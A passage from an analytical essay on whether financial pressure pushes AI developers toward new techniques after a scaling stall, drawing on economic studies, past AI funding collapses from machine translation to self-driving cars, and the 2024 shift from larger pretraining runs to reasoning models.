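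This fits the earlier identity for search spending, in which a stall reduces the total budget but raises the share that goes to new techniques. It doesn't show which effect is larger. Also, a patent in a field that is new to one company may be ordinary to everyone else.

### Start-ups in hot and cold markets

If established developers cut back, new companies might take over the search for new techniques, but their investors may become more cautious at the same time. Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf studied this in *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), using American start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2004. Venture capital is money that specialist funds invest in young companies in return for shares. They called a market hot when investors were funding many start-ups at once.

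Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that start-ups first funded in hot markets were less likely to go public, but those that did were worth more on the day they listed and had more patents, which were cited more often. They conclude that investors in hot markets took on riskier and more original companies. Carelessness alone would have led investors to fund more failures without funding more big successes. The most experienced investors also took on riskier and more original companies.

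Hot markets might be times when entrepreneurs have better ideas. To account for this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much money buyout funds, which mostly buy established companies, had raised one to two years earlier. When large institutions put more money into private investments of every kind, some of it reaches venture capital regardless of what start-ups are inventing. The results suggested that plentiful money itself made investors more willing to take risks.

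The likely reason is that start-ups raise money in stages. Suppose an investor can pay 5 for an experiment with a 20 per cent chance of a promising result, and a start-up with a promising result will be worth 50 to the investor if someone funds its next stage. In a hot market, the chance of finding that money is 90 per cent, so the experiment is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 50 = 9. In a cold market, the chance is 40 per cent, and the experiment is worth 4. The idea is equally good in both markets, but the investor funds it only in the first. (I.e. the numbers are only an illustration.)

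A new AI technique would need money in this way, first for small tests and then for a much more expensive training run. After a stall, an investor might believe in a small company's idea but doubt that anyone would pay for the large run. That doubt would matter less if the technique needed little computation, or if a rich developer was likely to buy any company with good early results. Many of the start-ups in the study were also from the internet boom, and later periods may not have as much money or enthusiasm.

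### Research after a stock-market listing

A company can escape some of these problems by selling shares to the public, but the listing may change what research it pursues. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein studied American companies that applied for a listing between 1985 and 2003, comparing those that completed it with those that withdrew.

Companies that withdraw their applications to go public may be weaker to begin with, so comparing them directly with companies that go ahead would be unfair. Bernstein therefore used movements in the NASDAQ share index soon after each company applied. A fall in the index makes a company more likely to withdraw but has little to do with the quality of its research. This let him compare companies that had gone ahead or withdrawn partly by luck.

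After listing, companies produced about as many patents as they would have otherwise, but each patent received roughly 40 per cent fewer citations. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed did less influential work. The companies also hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside, often by acquiring other firms, so part of their search for new technology moved outside the company.

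The companies in Bernstein's study had just raised capital by going public, yet their own research became less original, which counts against the idea that money is all a developer needs. Anthropic has now listed and OpenAI plans to, so something similar could happen to both. However, they are far larger than almost any company in the study, and investors who buy their shares already expect heavy spending on research. They could also afford to buy small companies with promising techniques, if any still existed after a stall.

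### What managers do when results disappoint

A company's budget limits what it can search for, but its managers still have to decide to search. Richard Cyert and James March described how managers make that decision in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Managers compare results with a target based on the company's past results and those of similar companies. When results fall short, they start searching for a solution. They first search close to where the problem appeared and close to what the company already does, and search more widely only if that fails.

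AI developers have very high targets, so they might start searching for solutions long before they were in financial danger. OpenAI, for example, still had large reserves when its revenue fell short in late 2026. But Cyert and March would expect a developer to start with solutions close to its current work, such as cheaper models, better products and changes to existing training, and to try a wholly different architecture only much later.

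Henrich Greve found in *A Behavioral Theory of R&D Expenditures and Innovations* (2003) that Japanese shipbuilders increased R&D relative to their size when their performance fell below target. They also did so when they had spare resources, which allowed staff to work on ideas with no immediate use. Low performance also made managers more willing to launch new products. The study supports the view that disappointing performance encourages research, but a stall in scaling might remove the spare resources that also encourage it.

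Other researchers expect the opposite reaction. Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton reviewed evidence on individuals, groups and organisations in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981). They argued that people under threat take in less information and fall back on what they know best. In organisations, senior managers also make more decisions themselves and concentrate on saving money. This may work for a familiar problem, but if conditions have changed, the company relies even more on methods that no longer work.

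Much of the evidence came from laboratory experiments on stress and case studies of organisations in crisis, so it doesn't show how often companies react this way. An AI developer could plausibly make the same mistake, because its managers and researchers know scaling best and an even larger training run could feel like the safe choice.

The two theories may apply to different degrees of trouble. A company that misses its target but expects to survive can afford to experiment, while one that fears bankruptcy may think only about survival. Pino Audia and Greve found evidence for this in *Less Likely to Fail* (2006), another study of shipbuilders. When performance fell below target, small companies took fewer risks, while large ones took as many as before or more. These risks were factory expansions, not research projects. In AI, the same shortfall could make Google bolder and a small developer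 more cautious.

### When pressure widens the search

The evidence suggests that financial pressure widens a company's search for new methods when the company believes its old method has permanently lost value, can still fund several years of work, and has people who already understand some alternatives. Pressure narrows the search when the company has to persuade outsiders to fund each stage, or when its managers fear for its survival. The same fall in returns could therefore widen the search if it causes a disappointing year at a company with ample reserves, but narrow it if it causes a funding crisis.

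None of the studies is a close match for AI developers, so the table sets out the main similarities and differences.

| Study | Similar to AI developers after a stall | Different from them |
|---|---|---|
| Popp | The usual method costs more, and some alternatives are ready to try | Customers still needed energy, and high prices rewarded anyone who could supply it |
| Hanlon | The usual method fails suddenly and sales fall | Better machinery was enough, and separate companies could develop and sell it |
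| Acemoglu and Linn | Research is slow, expensive and often fails | Companies could foresee demand many years ahead |
| Aghion and colleagues | Many developers depend on outside finance | Most of the firms were ordinary businesses in a general recession |
| Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf | New companies must raise money several times before they have much to sell | The start-ups needed far less money than a leading AI developer |
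| Bernstein | Developers face new shareholders and could lose researchers | The companies were much smaller, and their old methods hadn't necessarily stalled |
| Greve | A few large companies own expensive, specialised equipment | Shipbuilders worked in a mature industry with slower growth |

The French study deserves the most weight for a developer that loses money and needs investors, because it compares how firms with and without credit problems behaved in the same recessions. The cotton study is more relevant to a developer with large reserves, but even then it is mostly evidence that the developer would respond quickly to a small stall, such as one in a single training stage. British engineers knew what a better gin had to do and could test one in a season. If deep learning itself stalled, developers might have to search for years without knowing what kind of system they were looking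 for.

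## What followed when earlier AI methods stalled

Several times since the 1960s, a leading AI method has stopped improving fast enough to satisfy its funders. To judge whether financial pressure helped end these stalls, it is useful to ask of each one which method stalled, who was paying, what happened to the money, where the successor came from, and how long it took.

### Machine translation after the 1966 ALPAC report

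In the 1950s, American researchers tried to translate Russian into English with dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules. The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA funded this work for about a decade. In 1964, their joint group appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to judge the results. The National Academy of Sciences' *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, a chapter of the committee's 1966 report, gives the cost so far as "some $20 million". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks the true figure was closer to $12 or $13 million, because the total included other research and probably a lot of computer equipment.

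The committee found the machine translations poor and slow. According to Hutchins, one military office took 109 days to deliver a document by machine, mainly because of the time people spent correcting and producing it, while outside human translators took at least 65. Translators were also plentiful, and one government service had 4,000 under contract but used only about 300 of them in an average month. The committee wrote that it might have felt differently if it had found a "pressing need" for machine translation. American agencies had little reason to pay for a better method because they could hire another translator, unlike British cotton mills in the 1860s, which had to adapt their machinery or stand idle.

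Large-scale American funding stopped for about twenty years. It had already begun to shrink. Georgetown University's project received nothing after 1963, and Harvard's ended in 1964. Nelson (1967) reported that only a few American institutions still had translation projects. Wayne State University's project continued until 1972 and the University of Texas's until 1975.

The National Academy of Sciences chapter still recommends basic research on computer methods for studying language, and the committee's chairman told the Academy's president that the National Science Foundation should fund such work on a reasonably large scale. This did little for translation researchers. Hutchins recalls that for years afterwards an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful". He explains in *Machine Translation* that the researchers who revived the subject in the 1980s mostly used improved kinds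 of rules.

The larger change came from speech researchers at IBM. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) says that IBM started speech research in 1972 because its managers worried that customers might one day have all the computing power they needed, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would use a lot more. IBM was responding to a financial threat, but years in advance, while it was still rich. This is closer to Kurzweil's version of the argument, in which research begins before the old business fails, than to Alexander's.

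In 1987, Jelinek's group began to apply its statistical methods to translation. To translate a French sentence F, its program looked for the English sentence E that gave the largest value of

P(E) × P(F | E).

P(E) is the probability that someone would write the English sentence E, and P(F | E) is the probability that a translator would turn E into the French sentence F. For "Jean aime Marie", both "John loves Mary" and "loves John Mary" contain the right words, but P(E) is much higher for "John loves Mary".

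This program estimated the probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which by law appear in both English and French, so nobody had to write grammar rules for it. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, extracted about three million pairs of sentences. In their first experiment, they used 40,000 of these pairs to estimate 81 million parameters. The most likely French translation of "hear" was "bravo", because French-speaking members shout "Bravo!" when English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!"

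Warren Weaver suggested statistical translation in 1949, but other researchers soon gave it up on theoretical grounds. Brown and colleagues at IBM thought the real obstacles had been weak computers and a lack of machine-readable text. By 1990, computers were about 100,000 times faster than in 1950. Many specialists were still unconvinced. In 1988, an anonymous reviewer told the IBM group that by 1950 everyone had known the idea was mistaken, and that "the crude force of computers is not science".

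Financial pressure threatened IBM's translation project. Brown and Mercer (2013), in *Twenty Years of Bitext*, recall that when IBM was doing badly, the head of computer science called the project a luxury, and they feared he would cut it next. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, saved it with a three-year contract. DARPA's programme manager, Charles Wayne, also made them write down their methods for other researchers, though they would rather have spent the time on other things. Language Industry Monitor's *IBM* (1992) reported no clear sign that the company would soon turn its research lead into a product. In 1993, Brown and Mercer left for a hedge fund that offered them 50 per cent more pay.

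Other groups took over statistical translation. Germany's Verbmobil project, which ran from 1993 to 2000, employed about 100 scientists a year to build a system for translating speech about appointments and travel. According to Ney (2013), only about five scientists a year worked on the statistical method, from 1996. In a blind test in June 2000, judges found errors in 29 per cent of the statistical system's sentences, compared with 51 to 62 per cent for the three rival methods. Ney led the statistical group, so he had a stake in the comparison, but the difference is large. If Verbmobil had put all its staff on the favoured method, it would have missed the one with the fewest errors.

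Google launched a statistical translation service in 2006, forty years after the ALPAC report. Its chief translation researcher, Franz Och, told Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011) that the method's pioneers had come from speech recognition. Most of the researchers who lost their funding in the 1960s had no part in it.

### British AI after the 1973 Lighthill report

The Science Research Council funded British AI research, mainly at Edinburgh and Sussex. In 1972 it asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the subject, and he charged for 39 days' work. The Edinburgh researchers were quarrelling among themselves and, according to an overview published with Lighthill (1973), pressing the council to buy them an American computer. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) finds that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, although it presented the review as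 independent.

Lighthill thought research on automation had produced useful results, and that computers had helped people who studied the brain and the mind. He was much less impressed by attempts to build general-purpose robots and problem solvers. As the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes, he valued AI as a tool for other work but dismissed "pure" AI research.

His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. Many AI programs searched through possible sequences of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. If a program has 30 choices at each step, there are 810,000 sequences of four steps and about 656 billion of eight. A computer a thousand times faster can search only about two steps further in the same time. Returns to computing power diminished far more steeply for this method than they do for today's language models.

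British AI research then had little funding for about ten years. By 1979, Edinburgh's AI department had only four academic staff. In 1983 the government resumed funding through the £350 million Alvey programme, which covered several fields of computing, including AI. British researchers still hadn't overcome the combinatorial explosion, but Japan had announced a large computing programme and the government feared the competition.

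Much of Alvey's AI money went to expert systems, programs that apply large numbers of if-then rules collected from human specialists. They avoid some of the combinatorial explosion by using detailed knowledge of a narrow subject to rule out most possibilities. Lighthill had noticed that the successful programs of his time relied on such knowledge. Researchers at Stanford had begun work on DENDRAL, an early expert system for chemistry, in 1965, so the successor to the stalled methods already existed in another country, with other funders, when Lighthill wrote his report.

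Agar quotes a 1982 letter in which Lighthill claims that his report helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, because it let the university sideline Donald Michie, a prominent and controversial researcher. Lighthill could hardly be neutral about his own report, and the department's staff numbers are evidence against his claim.

The cuts also didn't shrink AI everywhere. The historian Thomas Haigh, who argues that there was no general AI winter in the 1970s, found that membership of the main American AI society grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Joining a society costs much less than running a laboratory, but this growth is a reason to doubt that only large grants kept the field going.

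### Expert systems and Lisp machines after 1987

Companies paid for much of the next boom. The computer maker Digital Equipment used an expert system called XCON to choose parts for customers' orders, and reportedly saved about $40 million in six years. By 1985, companies around the world were spending more than $1 billion on AI, mostly within their own AI departments. Several firms also sold Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers preferred.

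The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, after ordinary workstations from Sun and other companies had become fast enough to run the same programs at a lower price. Customers could switch easily because the replacement was already on sale, but the specialised manufacturers had little else to sell, and most of them had failed by the early 1990s.

Expert systems declined more slowly. They couldn't learn, they made absurd mistakes on unusual cases, and they became harder to maintain as they grew. In the worst case, engineers had to check every rule against every other, which meant about 500,000 pairs for 1,000 rules and about 50 million for 10,000. Each improvement therefore tended to cost more than the last.

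Two governments, including Japan's, had also invested heavily. Japan's Fifth Generation project, from 1982 to 1992, spent more than $400 million on computers designed to reason by making many logical inferences at once. The researchers built working machines, but ordinary computers were improving so quickly that few people wanted them. The Japanese trade ministry then started another ten-year programme, Real World Computing, which included research on neural networks. The ministry had chosen a promising direction twenty years before deep learning took off, but the decisive results came from elsewhere.

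The US agency DARPA spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which it hoped would produce machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. By 1985 the initiative was funding 92 projects at 60 institutions. In 1987 Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office and cut spending on AI "deeply and brutally", as the writer Pamela McCorduck put it. He didn't believe AI was the next wave in computing and wanted DARPA to concentrate on the most promising technologies.

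But Schwartz did pay for data that helped to replace hand-written rules. Jelinek visited him in 1987 to ask for large shared collections of text from which researchers could train statistical programs. Schwartz immediately told Charles Wayne to organise them, which led to the Linguistic Data Consortium, which still supplies such data. Wayne was also the official who rescued IBM's translation project. A disappointed funder cut the old method and backed a new one, as we would expect if financial pressure leads to new techniques. But DARPA had a government budget, so it didn't have to earn money from AI or persuade investors to stay.

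Programs that learned from data gradually replaced hand-written rules in much of AI research during the 1990s, about ten years after the expert-system boom ended. Some of the ideas came from speech recognition and some from universities, but few came from the companies that had sold expert systems. Judea Pearl, for example, worked on reasoning with probabilities at a university in Los Angeles.

### Neural networks from 1986 to 2012

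Neural networks stalled for longer, and their successor was largely a bigger version of the same method. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a famous demonstration of backpropagation. This procedure compares a network's output with the right answer, works backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts the connections to reduce it.

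Researchers expected neural networks with more layers to learn more complicated things, but had trouble training them, partly because the error signal could fade as it passed back from the output. If each layer passes on a quarter of the signal, less than a millionth is left after ten layers, and the layers nearest the input hardly learn. Data sets were also small and computers slow. In the 1990s, researchers at Bell Labs developed support vector machines, which were easier to train and often worked as well or better on small data sets. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton recall in *Deep Learning* (2015) that most machine-learning researchers had abandoned neural networks by the late 1990s.

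Some funders continued to support researchers who kept working on the stalled methods. Yann LeCun developed neural networks for reading handwriting at Bell Labs, part of the telephone company AT&T. By the end of the 1990s, machines based on this work were reading more than a tenth of all cheques in the United States. The machines did little to fund further research, because AT&T split itself up in 1996, and the researchers, the engineers and the business that sold the machines ended up in different companies. A product can therefore remain useful after a stall without paying for research into new techniques.

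Most of the other support was public. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked at publicly funded institutes in Germany and Switzerland, published the LSTM, a network designed to stop the error signal from fading over long sequences. In 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research started a small programme under Hinton that brought together LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers from several countries. These funders spent very little compared with today's developers, but they didn't expect a product within a year or two.

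Hinton later gave four reasons for the long delay. The data sets had been thousands of times too small and the computers millions of times too slow. Researchers had also set the networks' initial values badly and used the wrong kind of mathematical function in each unit. The last two were problems of technique that a determined researcher might have solved earlier, but no neural network laboratory had the means to fix the shortages of data and computing power.

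Neural networks needed faster chips and more data, and people with other aims supplied both. Video-game players paid for the development of graphics chips, which happened to suit neural networks and made them one of the winners of what Hooker calls the hardware lottery. Internet users uploaded the photographs from which Fei-Fei Li's university group built ImageNet. In 2012, Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the ImageNet competition with AlexNet. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next-best team.

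Companies then moved quickly. Google bought the three researchers' new company for a reported $44 million, and in 2013 it launched a photo search based on their kind of network, just over six months after it began adapting the research. This supports Alexander's belief that rich companies can adopt a proven technique within months. But the proof came 26 years after the backpropagation paper, and no crisis had forced Google to look for it.

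### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest earlier case to today's AI boom, because private companies spent enormous sums and progress fell years behind their promises. In October 2022, Max Chafkin reported in *Bloomberg Businessweek* that, by one estimate, the industry had spent about $100 billion. Ford had promised a car without a steering wheel for 2021 and General Motors (GM) had planned a driverless taxi service for 2019, but both companies missed their dates.

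Most developers of self-driving cars divided driving into stages. One part of the system identified the objects around the car, another predicted their movements, and another planned a route between them. Developers used neural networks to recognise objects but wrote many of the planning rules themselves. The systems could handle common situations fairly soon. Developers then had to deal with one rare situation after another, and each fix prevented fewer mistakes than the last.

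The table shows what happened to three large units that closed or changed hands and to two developers that survived.

| Developer | Main source of money | Sums | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving unit | Uber, Toyota, Denso, SoftBank | $1 billion from outside investors in 2019, as well as Uber's own spending | Sold to Aurora in December 2020, with a further $400 million from Uber |
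| Argo AI | Ford, Volkswagen | Commitments of about $3.6 billion | Closed in October 2022; Ford wrote off $2.7 billion |
| Cruise | GM, Honda, SoftBank | More than $10 billion from GM | GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 |
| Waymo | Alphabet, later also outside investors | $1.1 billion from 2009 to 2015; more than $11 billion in funding rounds from 2020 to 2024 | 250,000 paid rides a week by April 2025 |
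| Wayve | Venture capital, later SoftBank and others | $20 million in 2019, $200 million in 2022, $1.05 billion in 2024 | Develops driving software for carmakers |

Accidents, as well as slow progress, contributed to the closures. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended the company's permits. Argo's closure was closer to a simple loss of confidence. Ford said Argo had been unable to attract new investors and that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off.

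Ford and GM both moved their remaining effort to systems that assist a human driver. Cyert and March would have predicted this, since these systems were close to what the carmakers already sold and could earn money sooner. The financial pressure led both companies to a less ambitious product rather than a new way of building driverless cars.

Other developers were meanwhile trying end-to-end learning, which trains a whole system to turn sensor data into driving decisions, with few or no hand-written rules. This approach was already in use by 1989, when Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer from road images. It drove a van along a 400-metre path at half a metre per second. The van belonged to Navlab, a project related to the driving research in the Strategic Computing Initiative, so DARPA's disappointing programme had also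 helped produce an early version of end-to-end learning.

Nvidia revived the approach in 2016. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski and colleagues trained a much larger network on about 72 hours of driving and credited ALVINN as a forerunner. Nvidia sold chips to carmakers and had no robotaxi business to protect. Wayve, which two Cambridge researchers founded in 2017, used end-to-end learning from the start. It raised $200 million nine months before Argo closed, so at least some investors would fund a different method while losing patience with the usual one.

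Tesla brought end-to-end learning to far more drivers. It had sold a package called "Full Self-Driving" since 2016 without delivering a car that could drive itself. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, an engineer compared a planner that learned from human drivers to ChatGPT in December 2022 and persuaded Musk to try it. Tesla widely released a version based on this approach in early 2024, and Musk said it had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code.

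Tesla was under pressure to keep an old promise, but it wasn't short of money. It made a profit of more than $12 billion in 2022 and ended the year with about $22 billion in cash and short-term investments. It could also collect examples from millions of cars on the road. This fits evidence from other industries, where disappointing results encourage experiments at companies that can afford them. Language models, a part of AI that was advancing rapidly, inspired its new approach.

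Waymo's record makes it harder to call end-to-end learning the successor, because by mid-2025 Waymo had got further by steadily improving the old method than any company had by abandoning it. Alphabet funded Waymo through more than ten years of small revenue, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It kept its laser sensors and detailed maps and gradually replaced hand-written parts with learned ones. In 2024, its researchers published EMMA, an experimental end-to-end model based on Google's Gemini, but cautioned that it could process only a few camera images at a time and needed a lot of computing power. When Tesla opened a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, it still put an employee in the front seat.

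Some researchers also took new techniques with them when they left companies that gave up. Raquel Urtasun led research at Uber's self-driving unit, where her group worked on networks that combined perception and planning. After Uber sold the unit, she founded Waabi to build driverless trucks with a similar approach. Uber had stopped funding its own self-driving research, but it invested in Waabi.

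### How the cases compare

Delays in the table run from the stall to a successor that worked, unless the table gives another starting point. The dates are approximate because methods seldom stall or recover in a single year.

| Method that stalled | Who was paying | What happened to the money | Where the successor came from | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based machine translation | US government | Large American grants stopped for about 20 years | Speech researchers at IBM, with help from DARPA | About 22 years to the first statistical results, 40 to Google's service |
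| General problem solvers and robots in Britain | British government | Little funding for about 10 years | Expert systems from American universities | Already under development; British money returned after 10 years |
| Lisp machines | Companies and laboratories that bought them | Sales collapsed | Makers of ordinary workstations | Already on sale |
| Expert systems and logic machines | Companies and the US and Japanese governments | Companies left the field; DARPA moved some money to other work | Speech recognition and universities | About 10 years |
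| Small neural networks | Public funders and a few company laboratories | Most researchers and grants moved to other methods | Neural network researchers with more data and gaming chips | About 15 years after most researchers had left, 26 after the backpropagation paper |
| Self-driving systems with hand-written planning | Carmakers, technology companies and investors | Three large units closed or were sold, while others raised more | University research, Nvidia, Wayve and Tesla | About 3 years after the missed targets, 35 after ALVINN, and still unproven without a human in the car |

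Organisations under financial pressure seldom found the next method themselves. IBM's managers nearly cut the work on theirs, AT&T separated its researchers from their product, and Ford and GM retreated to driver assistance. DARPA redirected money in 1987, and Tesla changed methods after years of broken promises, but both could afford to. Neural networks benefited more from small sums given by patient funders than from any crisis.

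AI developers would probably need less time than this record suggests. Statistical translation, large neural networks and end-to-end driving all used ideas that researchers had proposed decades earlier, so Alexander is right that proposals can already exist when a method stalls. Researchers mainly lacked the computers and data to make those ideas work. From 1950 to 1990, computers became about 100,000 times faster. The computing power used in the largest AI training runs grows fourfold each year, and at that rate the same increase would take a little over eight years. Growth would slow after a stall, since it depends on rising budgets, but developers would begin the search for new techniques with the computers they already had.

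Old ideas that later succeeded were hard to recognise in advance. In 1988, an expert reviewer thought statistical translation was a proven mistake. Verbmobil's organisers later gave it a twentieth of their staff. Developers with spare computing power could test such ideas much sooner, but they might still lack the right data. IBM's researchers had the Canadian parliament's records only because a colleague heard about them from a stranger on a plane.

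The early programmes were also much smaller than today's. The Strategic Computing Initiative cost about $100 million a year, very roughly $270 million in today's money. That is about a twentieth of what Patel said companies such as OpenAI were each spending on experiments in 2025. Government funders could also abandon AI without losing a business, while OpenAI and Anthropic have little else to sell. Self-driving developers had comparable sums at stake, and their new methods reached customers within a few years of the missed targets, but even that was slower than Alexander's few months. The switch to reasoning models was faster, but it changed only one stage of training.

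In several of these cases, the successor also depended on a neighbouring field that was doing well. Translation borrowed from speech recognition, neural networks from video games and the internet, and self-driving cars from language models. Developers could still borrow from the rest of deep learning if only pretraining stalled, but they would have fewer fields to borrow from if deep learning itself stalled, because most neighbouring fields of AI now use it too.

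## The 2024 slowdown in pretraining and the move to reasoning models

In 2024, several leading AI developers found that larger pretraining runs improved their models less than they had hoped. OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September, and its rivals soon released their own. This episode is the most direct test so far of whether financial pressure produces new techniques, because it involved the same companies and much the same methods as the stall forecasters are trying to predict.

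Progress barely paused, which seems to favour Alexander's prediction of a few months of confusion. But this supports the argument from financial pressure only if the disappointing results led developers to reasoning models, so it matters whether the results came before the work on those models.

| Date | Larger models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | | OpenAI researchers test whether GPT-3 does better when they ask it to work step by step |
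| March 2022 | Gary Marcus warns that deep learning is hitting a wall | |
| Mid-2023 | A test run for GPT-4's successor goes slowly | |
| November 2023 | | The press reports on Q*, an OpenAI project on mathematical problems |
| April–May 2024 | Marcus says returns are diminishing; OpenAI probably starts its main training run for Orion, later GPT-4.5 | |
| July 2024 | | The press reports that Q* is now called Strawberry |
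| September 2024 | The Orion run probably ends | OpenAI releases o1-preview |
| November 2024 | Reuters, The Information and Bloomberg report disappointing models | Other leading developers are working on their own versions |
| January 2025 | | The Chinese developer DeepSeek releases R1 |
| February 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-4.5 | |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5, which probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 owes much of its improvement to reasoning training |

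### How serious the slowdown was

In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) recalls arguing in March 2022 that scaling laws might stop holding, and that they measure how well a model predicts words, which isn't the same as understanding them. Altman and LeCun mocked him. In April 2024 he argued that language models had reached diminishing returns, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, whose author made a similar prediction that June. But Marcus's first warning came a year before GPT-4, so a developer who acted on it would have missed a large improvement.

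By November 2024, people inside the companies were telling reporters something similar. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes the main reports. Some OpenAI employees told The Information that Orion improved on earlier models far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might be no better at coding. Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini model was below internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late. In *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), Sutskever, who would later speak of a new "age of research", said that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He had an interest in saying this, because he had just founded a company with much less money than its rivals.

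Altman replied on X that there was no wall. In a comment quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark agreed that larger models had gained less on difficult benchmarks than their predecessors had. But he thought scaling was continuing through reasoning, perhaps faster than before.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Altman had already announced that it would be OpenAI's last non-reasoning model, according to Fortune (2025). Lockwood calculates in *GPT 4.5* that developers had to pay 15 times as much for input and 10 times as much for output as they did with GPT-4o. Few customers would pay that for a model that wasn't clearly better at coding, one of the most profitable uses of AI.

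Part of the disappointment came from unfairly comparing GPT-4.5 with a full generation of GPT. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more computation for each full generation. For GPT-4.5, its engineers aimed for a tenfold increase. If each tenfold increase brings a similar gain, they should have expected about half the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

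Developers also lacked the chips for a larger test. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Training a model with 100 times GPT-4's computation would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for months, while OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. The slowdown therefore shows that the next step in pretraining was poor value in 2024, but doesn't show that it would remain so. Pretraining may have stalled, but that is only one stage of training, and the stall was brief if larger runs have since become worthwhile.

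### How developers train a reasoning model

Researchers had noticed years earlier that language models do better when they write out their work. In OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), Giambattista Parascandolo showed slides from 2021, the year he joined the company to study reasoning. He had asked GPT-3 how many kilograms of potatoes a shop sold if it sold 29 7-kilogram bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon. GPT-3 answered 46, the number of bags. When he asked it to think first, it worked out 203 kilograms for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, and gave the right total of 322.

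Getting models to reason through problems step by step worked only some of the time. Developers couldn't easily improve this reasoning by training models on more text, because people seldom write down everything they think while solving a problem. Reinforcement learning avoids that difficulty by letting the model produce its own examples.

A developer starts with a pretrained model and a large set of problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks. The model makes several attempts at each problem. A program checks the results, and training then adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

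OpenAI hasn't published its exact procedure, but DeepSeek has. Its method gives each attempt a score of

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The rarer a success is, the more strongly the procedure reinforces it. If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

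This helps explain why reasoning models didn't appear earlier. A model with a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem has a 56 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but a model with a 0.1 per cent chance will almost always fail all 16. The blogger jiwasawa, in *OpenAIを揺るがしたreasoningモデル開発の裏側*, quotes Noam Brown, one of o1's developers, as saying that a pretrained model needs a certain level of ability before it can benefit from extra thinking, and that GPT-2 would not have been good enough. Scaling up pretraining therefore helped make reasoning models possible.

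During training, the models began to identify mistakes, go back and try other approaches, which their developers hadn't directly taught them to do. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, without any human-written examples of reasoning, and reported that its score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

Reinforcement learning gave developers two new ways to use computation: they could do more of it during training, or let the finished model write for longer before it answered. They had previously spent very little on either. According to Epoch AI, developers had typically used about 100 times as much computation on pretraining as on everything after it. If pretraining costs $200 million and later training costs $2 million, tripling the first adds $400 million and tripling the second adds $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that, with the new methods, the extra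 $4 million was at least as useful as the extra $400 million. Answers were also cheap to produce. Noam Brown (2026) points out in *RL for LLMs* that an answer from ChatGPT without reasoning cost less than a penny.

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result. In February 2025, Marcus doubted that it would help much outside mathematics and coding, and he expected a major correction in AI investment, possibly soon. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, acknowledged part of the problem in *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), saying that reinforcement learning is hardest to apply to work such as creative writing, where two experts can disagree completely about which piece is better.

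### Why OpenAI looked for it

OpenAI began this work well before anyone could have known Orion would disappoint. Parascandolo ran experiments in 2021, and Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* mentions an unconfirmed project from the same year, GPT-Zero, in which Sutskever reportedly explored giving models more time to think. News of Q* came out in November 2023, and Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* recounts how the project became Strawberry and then o1-preview.

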